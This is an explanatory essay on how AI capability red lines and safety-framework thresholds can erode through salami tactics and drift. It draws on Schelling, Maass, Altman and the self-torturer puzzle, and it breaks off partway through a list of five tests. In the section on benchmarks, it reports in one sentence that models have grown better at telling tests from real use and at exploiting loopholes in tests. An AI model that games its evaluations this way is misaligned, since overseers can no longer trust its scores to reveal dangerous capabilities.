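# Salami tactics and the erosion of AI capability red lines

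## What are salami tactics, and what is an AI red line?

Salami tactics are a way of achieving a large goal through a series of steps, each too small to provoke the response that the whole would. The term comes from diplomacy and war, where the goal is usually territory or influence, but the pattern can appear wherever one party has set a limit and another has reason to exceed it. Proposed limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are vulnerable to salami tactics because many are defined by quantities that can increase gradually, such as the computation used to train a model or its test scores.

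The usual illustration of salami tactics comes from the American economist and strategist Thomas Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*. Parents tell their child not to go in the water. He sits on the bank and dips his bare feet, which does not yet count as being "in". If nobody objects, he stands up, and he is no wetter than before. While his parents think that over, he starts to wade, at first no deeper, then a little deeper, arguing that his trips back and forth cancel out. Before long they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

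The parents never decide to give way. Each step seems trivial because they compare it with what the child was doing a moment earlier, when they should compare it with the rule. The rule is also less clear than it sounds, because it doesn't specify whether a child with only his feet in the water counts as "in the water."

Schelling argues that nobody can define a commitment in every detail. No government goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. Some amount of trespass will therefore bring no response, and usually neither side knows exactly how much. An intruder can find out by probing. It stops a convoy or flies over a frontier, and calls the incident an accident if anyone protests. If nobody does, it carries on and the trespass becomes a precedent. The defender is in the weakest position where there is "no sharp qualitative division between a minor transgression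 and a major affront". The intruder can then start below the level that would provoke a reaction and increase the intrusion so gradually that no single day's change justifies one. Schelling thought the method could fail, and gave the example of the Soviet Union, which used it in Cuba for a long time before finding that American patience had a limit.

The phrase "salami tactics" comes from Hungary, where the Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi used it to describe how his party broke up the Smallholders' Party in the 1940s. The Smallholders had won 56 per cent of the vote in November 1945. In *How we took over Hungary* (1952), an address printed in a Hungarian journal, Rákosi recalled that the Communists made the Smallholders expel their own members a group at a time, and started with modest demands so that their opponents would not unite.

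Scholars have since narrowed the term. Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) uses game theory to model when the method is worthwhile. Its definition requires a lasting rivalry and a series, or at least the prospect of a series, of limited faits accomplis. A fait accompli is a change made without the other side's consent, which that side must then either accept or work to reverse. AI fits this definition only in part. Releasing a more capable model changes the situation for everyone else, and others may find the change hard to undo. But a company that trains each model somewhat larger than the last is normally trying to beat its competitors, and may not have thought about wearing down a regulator's resolve.

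Slicing means deliberately crossing a line in small steps, while drift means gradually crossing or moving a line without anyone planning it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes one way drift can happen. Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. If the baseline is, for example, the models already on the market, it rises with every release. Each new model then adds little risk, but the total can grow without anyone intending or detecting it.

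### Red lines and thresholds

A red line consists of a stated limit and the serious response that crossing it should bring. *All Blushes of Autumn*, a PONARS Eurasia memo on the war in Ukraine, adopts the French strategist Bruno Tertrais's wording, which includes both a threshold that an adversary might deliberately cross and counteraction if it does. According to the memo, by 2023 Western governments had increased their arms supplies to Ukraine and Russia had lost territory it claimed to have annexed. Russia had not seriously responded, which made its red lines seem to be moving or never to have existed. The memo concludes that the West had probably not crossed them yet. It was hard for outsiders to tell whether a line had not been crossed or Russia had never intended to enforce it.

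A threshold is a point on a scale at which some duty or response begins. Passing it may require a company to file a report or tighten its security, after which work continues. A threshold is a red line only if the company's response is to stop work, or if someone else will make it stop.

Capability thresholds and red lines both appear in safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers publish how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Three leading companies had published relatively detailed frameworks by December 2024, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one during 2025. The frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that the developer names in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces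 one of Anthropic's, the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people who have only a basic technical background. A model that reaches this threshold needs stronger safeguards, but Anthropic may still build and sell it, so the threshold is not a red line. OpenAI's framework includes a red line for models above a critical level of skill at cyberattack, committing the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The campaign Global Call for AI Red Lines cites this commitment as evidence that companies have begun to put red lines into practice.

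Many commitments combine an ordinary threshold with a red line. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the common form, an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. The commitment works as an ordinary threshold while the protections are ready on time. If they are late, it becomes a red line, at the point when the developer has the most to lose by honouring it.

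Campaigners often use "red line" in a stricter sense. The Global Call defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. This idea has a separate origin, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines. The drafters of those treaties considered some risks intolerable in themselves and sought to rule them out rather than reduce them to an acceptable level. This kind of prohibition applies to an act, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, whereas a capability threshold marks a level of capability.

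The difference matters for salami tactics because an act leaves less room for degrees, though it still leaves some. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, acknowledges that a prohibition often begins with one boundary around what is clearly acceptable and another around what is clearly unacceptable, and that case studies must narrow the grey area between them. Its example of a hard case is a ban on AI systems that seek power. A system that asks for more computing time to finish a harmless job has, in a sense, sought power. A ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval is easier to state, because copying is an identifiable event.

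### The scales

Lines that depend on how capable a system is need something to measure, and proposals draw on three quantities in particular.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of examples. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. (The same letters often appear in measures of speed, where they mean operations per second, but training compute is a total.) Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law blog's summary of the findings of Bengio and colleagues, puts the largest training runs of 2025 at probably more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. An advanced AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so such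 a run would take one chip about three thousand years, or a hundred thousand chips at full speed less than two weeks.

Compute appeals to rule-makers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when stopping is still easy. But it measures what went into a model and is only a rough indicator of what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

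Test scores come closer to measuring ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare models. But its tasks can be much easier than the dangerous activity they are meant to warn about. Karnofsky points out that early company tests checked, for example, whether a model could answer questions about chemical and biological weapons. A model that failed could not coach an amateur through making one, but passing was little evidence that it could. He proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, and even a good result would leave some doubt about what would happen outside the laboratory. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting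 loopholes in the tests, so a low score is less reassuring than it once was.

In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers were divided on whether red lines are a good idea at all, and they identified a problem that affects every numerical red line. The more precisely someone specifies a limit, for example as a score on a named benchmark, the less closely it matches the risk that prompted it. A looser phrase such as "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the original concern but doesn't specify anything to measure. One participant, formerly at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which seems a fair description of numerical limits.

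Autonomy, the last of the three, means how long and how freely a system works on its own. Researchers commonly measure how long by the time a person would need for the same task. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. How freely a system works is harder to quantify, because it depends on conditions such as whether a person approves each action and what the system can access. An organisation can relax these conditions one permission at a time.

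None of these scales has a natural break. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is not different in kind from one trained with nine-tenths as much, nor is an eight-hour task different in kind from a seven-hour one. Abilities are also uneven. The same system may excel at difficult problems and fail at some that look simple, so the level a model is said to have reached depends partly on which tasks the examiners chose. A developer that would rather not have crossed a line will usually be able to argue that it hasn't.

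### Who draws the lines, and what they can threaten

Developers have the most direct means of stopping, since they can withhold a model from release or end a training run immediately. But they have to enforce the threat against themselves. In Schelling's story, the parents and the child want different things, while a company with a safety framework has to act as both parent and child. Outside pressure helps somewhat. Jackson and colleagues recount that 16 developers signed commitments on frontier AI safety at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including a pledge to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Most such measures were still voluntary in early 2026.

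Legislatures can make a limit compulsory and enforce it with licences, audits and penalties. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans some uses of AI, including public social scoring and subliminal manipulation. Laws in several places also set requirements for models trained with more than a stated amount of compute. Most of these requirements concern testing and disclosure, so the compute levels that trigger them are thresholds rather than red lines.

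A state that fears a rival's AI programme can threaten force or sanctions if the programme passes a stated limit, or try to cut off the rival's supply of advanced chips. The closest precedent for such threats is nuclear. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, studied states that make them over another country's nuclear capability, and noted that the limit can be set at many points, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. Each choice leaves weaknesses that a determined country can exploit while keeping the punishment small. Agreement between the powers on AI is much narrower so far. In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they attached no penalty to the principle.

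Scientists and campaigners can propose red lines and make them embarrassing to cross, but they cannot stop anyone from crossing them. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 where researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton called for red lines in AI development. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the same series of dialogues, put the onus on developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025 and asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers later reported that the same six areas of concern came up at every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass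 manipulation and children's safety.

Agreement on the areas does not settle where to draw the line in each one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the international debate is largely about capabilities, and about requiring developers to show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability. Capabilities come in degrees. A model that gives a would-be poisoner slightly better advice than last year's model is a small step, like the child standing up. If AI capabilities rise smoothly, where can anyone draw a line so that others will notice when it is crossed and respond?

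## Why do small steps get past a line that would stop a large one?

Even a careful, resolute defender can notice every small step towards a line and still let each one pass, because each time responding would harm it more than the step would. Schelling described the moves an intruder uses to bring this about, and political scientists have since worked out when giving way is rational.

### From the first probe to the raised threshold

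Every commitment has a threshold below which it does not operate, partly because nobody can define a commitment in every detail. *The Art of Commitment* gives the burden of enforcement as another reason. People who guard their rights jealously will still overlook a minor trespass if the alternative is an expensive lawsuit. Governments also leave the threshold vague on purpose. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration announced that the United States might or might not respond to a Chinese attack on the island of Quemoy, depending on whether it looked like the start of an attack on Formosa (Taiwan). This let Washington avoid promising to fight over a small island, but it also gave Beijing reason to think it could get away with some attacks.

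An intruder that probes for this threshold keeps an excuse ready. The excuse gives the defender a reason not to retaliate and lets the intruder withdraw without appearing to back down, so a failed probe does the intruder little harm. Schelling thought that Soviet-bloc countries usually sent "volunteers" into foreign conflicts for this purpose. The volunteers did not quite trigger the Western commitment, but their presence made that commitment look weak.

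If a defender stays silent about the first trespass, it sets a precedent, and the intruder can claim something like squatters' rights. To object to the second trespass, the defender has to explain why it accepted the first and show that the second is worse enough to matter, but the intruder controls how much worse it is. This raises the threshold for a response, and the next probe starts from that new level.

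In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) imagines the Soviet Union taking West Berlin in small steps. It sends military advisers to help an ally organise its defences, then tank brigades to train the ally's troops. It stages a few incidents on the edge of West Berlin and moves in a division to keep things calm. Citing the same incidents, it closes the road into the city as an exercise of sovereignty. When West Berlin begins to run short of supplies, the East Germans offer to provide them. At each stage the Americans ask whether this is an invasion, and each time they have a plausible reason to say no. Earlier steps also make later ones easier to justify, as the incidents do for moving in the division and closing the road.

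An unanswered step makes the defender's job harder because it turns a problem of deterrence into one of what Schelling calls compellence. Deterrence means keeping someone from starting something, while compellence means making someone act. To deter, a defender can announce its threat and wait, leaving the first move to the other side. To compel, it must move first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. It must also set a deadline and say how far back the intruder must go. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, quotes an older description of the fait accompli as "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate". He treats salami tactics as the gradual kind of fait accompli, and contrasts them with decisive ones such as Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which was complete in a single act.

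Salami tactics depend on guessing the threshold correctly. Schelling suspected that the planners of the Korean War hoped the opening incident would be too small to bring in the United States, and that they badly misjudged this.

### When giving way is rational

Maass's model in *Salami Tactics* has two players, a state and its rival, and two stages. In the first stage, the state decides whether to launch a limited fait accompli. If it does, it incurs some loss and gains some influence, and it may expect success to make further gains possible. In the second stage, the rival either accepts the change or retaliates.

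Suppose the rival accepts. It loses the influence the state has just gained, called i, and it also expects some further loss, x, because the state may come back for more. If it retaliates instead, it pays a cost r and has a probability v of reversing the change, which would save both i and x. Retaliation makes sense only if the expected saving is greater than the cost. The rival should therefore accept whenever

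r > v × (i + x).

A state that can count on acceptance should go ahead whenever its present and future gains exceed the cost of the operation. Its estimate of those future gains may differ from the rival's x, because the state has some idea of its own plans and the rival has to guess at them. Many earlier models gave both sides the same view of the future, so they left out this difference, which a patient intruder can exploit.

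In the model, salami tactics appeal most to a state when its rival would suffer badly from retaliating, the rival is unlikely to be able to reverse the change, the fait accompli is easy to carry out, the rival has little fear of further losses, and the state itself expects further gains. A state can also try to create these conditions, for instance by fortifying what it has just taken or by insisting that it wants nothing more.

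Maass's main case is the American annexation of Florida from Spain between 1810 and 1819. Retaliation would have been ruinous for Spain, whose empire in Latin America was already collapsing, while the American steps required few resources. President Madison sent one agent to encourage revolt in West Florida, local rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge, and Madison annexed the surrounding district a month later. In 1812 another agent took Amelia Island, off the Atlantic coast, with 70 Georgians and nine Floridians. Madison disavowed him in public but told the governor of Georgia not to force the rebels to give the land back. By 1818 General Andrew Jackson had seized every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine, leaving Spain with almost no foothold from which to reverse the process.

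The United States also tried to calm Spanish fears about the future by blaming each incursion on people acting without authority and by accepting, in the final treaty, a firm boundary with Spanish Mexico, the concession Spain most wanted. Six years later John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated that treaty, told his envoy in Mexico to ask about moving the boundary. Maass chose Florida, and a second case on Russia in Georgia and Ukraine, because they fitted the model closely. The cases show how the five conditions can work together, but not how often states in the same position hold back.

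A state may cross a line even when it expects punishment, provided that the punishment is unlikely to undo the gain. Maass thinks that Vladimir Putin probably expected sanctions when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. By the end of 2015 the Russian prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion, and Russia still had Crimea. Whether a penalty of this kind deters anyone depends on how much they want what they would gain by crossing the line.

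As evidence that states prefer the accomplished fact, or fait accompli, to the threat, Maass cites Dan Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion*. Altman counted 112 occasions between 1918 and 2016 when a state seized territory by fait accompli, and only 13 when a publicly declared threat led another state to hand territory over. Maass concludes that states were roughly nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by threat. The figures compare how often each method produced territory, which doesn't show that a given land grab is more likely to succeed than a given threat, since states may simply try land grabs more often. The count also excludes private threats.

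Altman's later book covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. According to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, he finds that states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, whereas they now more often seize a small region and then try to avoid war. He also finds that miscalculated seizures set off many of the wars since 1945.

### A worked example

This example simplifies Maass's rule and uses invented numbers. A defender stands to lose 100 units. A response uses up 12 units and succeeds half the time. If the intruder tries to take everything at once, a response saves 50 units on average, more than the 12 it uses up, so the defender responds.

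Now the intruder takes 5 at a time. Let F be the loss still to come after the present slice, and let q be the defender's belief, between 0 and 1, that the rest will in fact follow. The defender responds if

0.5 × (5 + q × F) > 12.

For the first slice, F is 95. The slice alone contributes only 2.5 (half of 5), which is too little to justify a response, so the left-hand side passes 12 only if q is above 0.2. On these numbers, a defender that sees less than a one-in-five chance of losing the rest will rightly let the first slice go.

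Each slice gives the defender more evidence of what is happening but leaves it less to save, so it must be surer than before to justify acting.

| Slice | Loss still to come (F) | Belief needed to justify a response |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 95 | above 20% |
| 5th | 75 | above 25% |
| 10th | 50 | above 38% |
| 15th | 25 | above 76% |
| 16th | 20 | above 95% |
| 17th | 15 | none is enough |

Once F falls below 19, even certainty does not justify a response. The intruder could therefore take the last four slices without provoking one, even after announcing them in advance.

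The outcome depends heavily on how fast the defender becomes suspicious. Suppose its suspicion starts at 10 per cent. If each slice raises this by five percentage points, the defender responds to the fourth slice, having lost 15 of the 100 at stake. If each slice raises it by only two points, its suspicion never catches up with the level required for a response, and the defender loses all 100 while following its own rule throughout. A defender that waits for proof is in this second position. So is one that assumes it can always respond to the next slice, because it underestimates the future loss, and by the seventeenth slice it is too late to respond.

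The example also assumes that a response can save only the present slice and later ones. Suppose instead that one response had an even chance of winning back everything taken so far. By the fifth slice the accumulated loss is 25, so the expected recovery is 12.5, and the defender would respond even if it were sure that the intruder had finished. Slicing works much better when each gain is hard to undo, which is why Maass's states hurry to consolidate. Maass also notes a psychological reason to hurry, which is that people are slow to accept a loss as the new normal. Such a defender compares each step with the original position, so the total bothers it sooner. Schelling's parents made the mistake of comparing each step only with the one just before it.

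### Drift, which needs no opponent

Salami tactics require someone who wants what lies beyond the line, but a person can also drift past a line alone. Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) presents a well-known philosophical puzzle about this kind of drift, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sets out the puzzle's structure.

A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones cause excruciating pain. Once a week he may try all the settings and compare them. He then returns to the one he was on and decides whether to move up by one. If he does, he receives $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down.

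Each week, the next setting feels the same and comes with $10,000, so he prefers it. If he acts on that preference every time, he ends up at setting 1,000 with $10 million and, as White (2017) describes the case, in so much pain that he would return all the money to have the device turned off. He prefers each setting to the one before it, yet he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Because his preferences are circular, he cannot rank the settings from best to worst, and comparing neighbouring settings never gives him a reason to stop.

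A rival in Maass's model gives way partly because it doesn't know what the other side intends, so better information would help. The self-torturer knows where his steps lead, because every week he can feel exactly what setting 1,000 is like, and he keeps taking them. Quinn thought that "most of us are like him in one way or another". For example, one more bite of food gives pleasure and makes no visible difference to anyone's figure, though many bites do.

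The main reply is that neighbouring settings do differ. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy made this reply in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), and Tenenbaum and Raffman explain it in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Suppose the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. Since the first and last settings plainly differ, how often he uses each description must change somewhere along the way. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time, and the next setting 96 and 4 per cent. That is evidence of slightly more pain at the higher setting, even if he cannot feel the difference on any one occasion. At some point the extra pain he should expect will outweigh another $10,000, and a rational man would stop there.

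Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the man may care only about how he feels now, and the statistics do not change that. Their other objection, which is more troubling for AI, is that there may be no tipping point to find. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of causing cancer. A smoker who finds the first cigarette worth the risk faces the same trade-off with the second and with the ten-thousandth, but over many years cancer becomes almost certain.

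The danger from AI could grow a little with each model, or each release could carry about the same small chance of disaster. In the first case, the reply by Arntzenius and McCarthy has some practical value. Repeating a test enough times may reveal a difference between a new model and the last one that a single run misses, and a comparison with a model from three years ago will reveal more than a comparison with last month's. In the second case, measuring the difference between neighbouring models will not reveal a place to stop.

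Drift can also lead a defender to underestimate q, which in the worked example is the chance that the rest of the loss will follow, from whatever cause. With an intruder, q is close to the chance that the other side is planning to take the rest. With drift, the people taking each step may have no plan beyond it, so they can truthfully give the excuse that Schelling's intruder has to invent, that nobody meant it. A defender who estimates q by looking for a plan will then find none and put q near zero, even though the rest of the loss may still follow.

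### A developer and its regulator, a state and its rival

Maass's conditions concern territory, but they carry over fairly well to a developer that faces a regulator, starting with the drawbacks of retaliation. Ordering a widely used model off the market would disrupt the businesses that rely on it and invite a lawsuit, and the developer would warn that foreign competitors will take its place. A regulator with no effective milder sanction will hesitate to ban a model that is only slightly above a limit.

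Whether the step can be reversed depends on how the developer has released the model. If customers use the model through the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone may have copies and no order can recover them all. In both cases the developer's staff still know how to build the model.

Crossing the regulator's line may cost a developer nothing on balance, because although training a large model is extremely expensive, the developer expects customers to pay for it. Madison's fait accompli in Florida, by contrast, required spending he would not otherwise have made. The developer also expects further gains, since revenue and experience from one model go into the next.

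Fear of future losses affects an AI regulator differently than it affected Spain. Spain could hope that the Americans would stop, but a regulator knows that another model is coming, because developers rarely hide their intention to build one. The regulator doesn't know whether later models will be dangerous, and there may be nobody who can tell it. The developer can keep q low without concealing any plan, by pointing out that the last few models did no great harm. Each uneventful release strengthens that argument, whereas each slice of Florida should have made Spain more suspicious. Fines have the same problem as the sanctions over Crimea. If a fine leaves the model in use and costs less than the model earns, the developer can treat it as a business expense.

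The stakes are larger between two states, which creates reasons both for and against responding early. A government may fear that a rival's lead in AI would become permanent, which makes F, the loss still to come, very large. If F in the worked example were 1,000 instead of 95, a belief of 2 per cent would justify answering the first slice. Rivals also tend to think the worst of each other, as Maass observes, so q is likely to be higher than between a company and its regulator. Both are reasons for a state to respond early.

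But responding would also do the state more harm. If the only effective response is an attack on a data centre, it risks war, perhaps between nuclear powers. If the harm from responding is ten times greater, 120 instead of 12, the belief needed to answer the first slice goes back up to 23.5 per cent. Destroying the machines would also leave the researchers and any copied models, so the state might gain only a delay. Restricting the rival's supply of chips is much less dangerous, but it works slowly. The rival can also take its steps at home, possibly in secret, and can always offer a civilian explanation. These conditions favour salami tactics, and strategists disagree about whether a threat of sabotage could overcome them when the rival is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

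### Where the analogy fails

Maass's model assumes a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. That is roughly true of Florida and may be true of two states racing for military advantage, but it describes a developer and a regulator poorly. The public that the regulator protects also uses the models, and often benefits from each one. A regulator considering whether to object to a small step may therefore be deciding whether to give up a small gain that carries a risk, like the self-torturer's next $10,000, rather than whether a small loss justifies a response.

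Developers also cross lines without meaning to, unlike General Jackson, who knew when he was entering a Spanish fort. A company that trains a larger model to write better software may learn only weeks later, from test results, that the model has also become better at breaking into computers. The company began training before anyone knew that the line was involved, so there was no single moment when a warning could have stopped it. Threats can make a developer more careful about what it trains and how often it tests, but they cannot deter it from a crossing it did not foresee.

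Finally, when a developer sets a red line in its own safety framework, enforcing it means giving up a product rather than retaliating against a rival. The developer knows its own plans, so the uncertainty that protects an intruder in Maass's model largely disappears. Like the self-torturer, it can foresee the later steps and still find the next one attractive. It can also publish a new line, which the United States could not do with Spain's frontier. If it does so before the model is ready, no line is crossed, and critics have to argue about the revision of a company document.

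## What makes a line hard to cross by small steps?

Some lines resist small steps much better than others, and Schelling's explanation starts with how people coordinate when they cannot talk. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people to imagine having to meet someone in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Many other places and times would have worked as well, but these stood out, and each person could expect the other to notice that. An option that people settle on this way is called a focal point.

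In "The Idiom of Military Action", a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling applied the same idea to enemies at war. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints the chapter's main passages. Schelling's chief example is the Korean War, which both sides fought ferociously but within limits. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River into China. Its enemies did not bomb South Korea or American bases in Japan. No treaty set these limits, and each side showed what it would accept mainly by what it did and refrained from doing.

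### "No gas" and "some gas"

The armies of the Second World War did not use gas against each other in Europe. The European participants had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed it, but Schelling doubted that the signatures explained much. The Protocol was an agreement they could keep if they chose to, and the only way to enforce it was to threaten to use gas in return.

The two sides could have restrained themselves in other ways, such as by using gas only against soldiers or only in defence. Schelling thought that some of these rules might have made sense, and that many would have been fairer. But "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, while "no gas" is simple and unambiguous.

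An army that uses no gas is much easier for its enemy to understand than one that uses gas only against soldiers. Suppose an army wants to propose the rule "only against soldiers". It cannot send the enemy a draft, so it releases gas over a trench. The enemy has to work out the rule from the attack, which also fits "only at the front", "only when desperate" or no rule at all. If the enemy guesses wrong and replies with gas on a town, the two sides may not get a second chance to agree on anything.

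Schelling made the same argument about nuclear weapons. All-or-none distinctions, he wrote, have a simplicity "that differences of degree do not have". If ten weapons are acceptable, it is hard to say why eleven or a hundred are not. If an army may use them only when its situation is desperate, someone must decide how desperate is enough. Even an exception for one unique target, such as a bridge over the Yalu, would make it easier to find a second target almost as compelling.

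A limit can also stand out for reasons other than being all-or-none. The Yalu stood out as both a river and a national boundary. Lines of latitude are arbitrary, but they are "on everybody's map", so rivals can use one when they need a line and have no better option.

The war in Ukraine gives some more recent support. *The Paradoxes of Escalation in Ukraine* describes how rivals in a limited war test what the other will tolerate and usually converge on shared limits, guided by history, geography and widely recognised distinctions between kinds of conduct. RAND's *The Escalation Fixation* (2022) examined the limits the United States had placed on its own help for Ukraine. By May 2022, only the bar on direct American military involvement had held. Others had blurred, including the distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

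Schelling would have predicted this, since whether American troops are fighting is usually closer to a yes-or-no question than whether a weapon is defensive. But direct involvement was also the step most likely to start a war between nuclear powers, so the bar on it may have held because of the danger rather than its clarity. The other limits also gave way for reasons besides vagueness. According to RAND, Russia never reciprocated the West's restraint, and its atrocities increased the public pressure to do more.

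### Expectation can hold a line in place

A line can hold even where there is no jump in physical harm. A small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than a large quantity of ordinary explosive, and Schelling asked why anyone should treat the two differently. His answer was that "everybody knows the difference." Leaders will be reluctant to authorise the first nuclear weapon if they all believe that its use makes a war more dangerous and expect the others to believe it too, whatever the belief is based on. The belief can also be partly self-fulfilling, because leaders who expect rapid escalation may act in ways that bring it about.

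Such expectations build up over time. Schelling thought the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Korea was a major influence on the later inhibition against using them. If the United States had wanted to be free to use them whenever convenient, it would have had a strong reason to use some in Korea even without a military need, so that people would come to see them as ordinary weapons. By 1964 President Johnson could point to nineteen years without nuclear attack, and Schelling remarked that this record was part of the reason for restraint. In his preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, he was thankful that there had still been no further nuclear attack.

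Expecting a consequence does not always make it happen. Some people believed that general war would follow automatically if American and Soviet infantry ever fired on each other, but Schelling found it hard to see how even a strong belief in this could have made it true.

### California and Berlin

Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* uses a hypothetical Soviet seizure of California to explain why a defender will fight over the first step across some lines. If the United States let the Soviets have California, it could not persuade them that it would fight for Oregon or Florida, Schelling argues. They would have little reason to believe a promise to stop them at the Mississippi. They might even accuse the United States of bad faith if it fought for Texas, since its failure to defend California had implied that they could have Texas too.

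In the worked example above, a defender could rightly ignore the first slice if it saw less than a one-in-five chance of losing the rest. In the California case, giving up the first slice also gives up the principle that protects the others. If that raises the chance of losing the rest to 80 per cent, a response saves about 40 units on average and uses up 12, so the defender should respond at once. The disadvantage of such a line is that once an intruder has crossed it unopposed, both sides have to look for another place to stop, and there may not be one.

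Schelling wrote that the homeland needs "an absolute definition". A government can call its homeland inviolable only if it knows exactly what the word covers, and territories with different grades of membership make that harder. He thought the Soviet bloc was losing this clarity. It had once been nearly a single piece of land that one curve on a globe could enclose, with Yugoslavia as the only doubtful case. Cuba was an ocean away and only loosely attached, so belonging to the bloc became a matter of degree. If Moscow hedged its promise to Cuba, people could start to wonder about its other promises.

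Geography helped the United States, because no local war was likely to spill over into California, whereas a bombing campaign in a Central European war could creep towards Moscow with no natural break at the Soviet border. Schelling admitted that even the American homeland was not entirely all-or-nothing, since Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had suggested that an attack on military bases might deserve a different response from an attack on cities.

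In Cold War Berlin, Western governments had a clear commitment to the western sector and a much vaguer one to the city as a whole. The western sector was a clearly defined area with Western troops in it, and it was small enough that even minor encroachments would be noticed. Soviet forces did not dare to invade it. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could interpret their obligations to the whole city as not requiring force, and they did. Clear definition may not explain all of this difference, because Western governments also cared more about the sector where their own soldiers were.

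### The gaps that states exploit

Dan Altman, whose count of territorial seizures appeared earlier, argues in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) that states in a crisis often look for ways around each other's red lines and take what they can without unambiguously using force. Much other research treats a crisis as a contest of resolve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will fight.

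His main case is the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49. Soviet forces closed the land routes into West Berlin without firing on anyone, which left the Western powers to fire the first shot if they tried to force a convoy through. The Western powers flew supplies in instead. Soviet forces could then stop the supplies only by firing first on transport planes, and they let the planes pass.

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) identifies four weaknesses in a red line that invite such moves. The line may be arbitrary, with nothing to distinguish what lies on either side of it. It may be imprecise, so that the parties can disagree about where it runs. It may be unverifiable, if the defender cannot establish that it was crossed. Or it may be incomplete, leaving open another route to the same gain, as the air route was left open in Berlin.

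Altman tested part of this theory on land grabs since 1918. Two-thirds of them targeted a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or a stretch of border whose position was unclear. This suggests that intruders look for gaps, though states may also seize disputed places because they sincerely believe they own them. Few of the seizures were part of a series by one state against another, so they are better evidence that states find gaps than that they widen them step by step.

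Islands also show that a clear boundary achieves little by itself. The edge of an island is obvious, and landing soldiers there is usually visible and deliberate. Yet Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only one, in the Falklands, provoked a war, and no outside country fired a shot to defend any of the victims. He concluded that a clear declaratory policy "is no panacea". A clear line makes it harder for an intruder to advance unnoticed or excuse its actions, but the defender must still think the place worth fighting for.

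### Five tests

Schelling's argument and Altman's four weaknesses suggest five questions to ask about a proposed red line, whether for armies or for AI.

1. Is the line a yes-or-no matter? "None" passes, while "not too much" fails, because anyone just below the limit can argue that a little more makes no real difference.

2. Can others see the crossing when it happens? A defender who finds out a year later has to undo a fait accompli, which is usually harder than preventing one.

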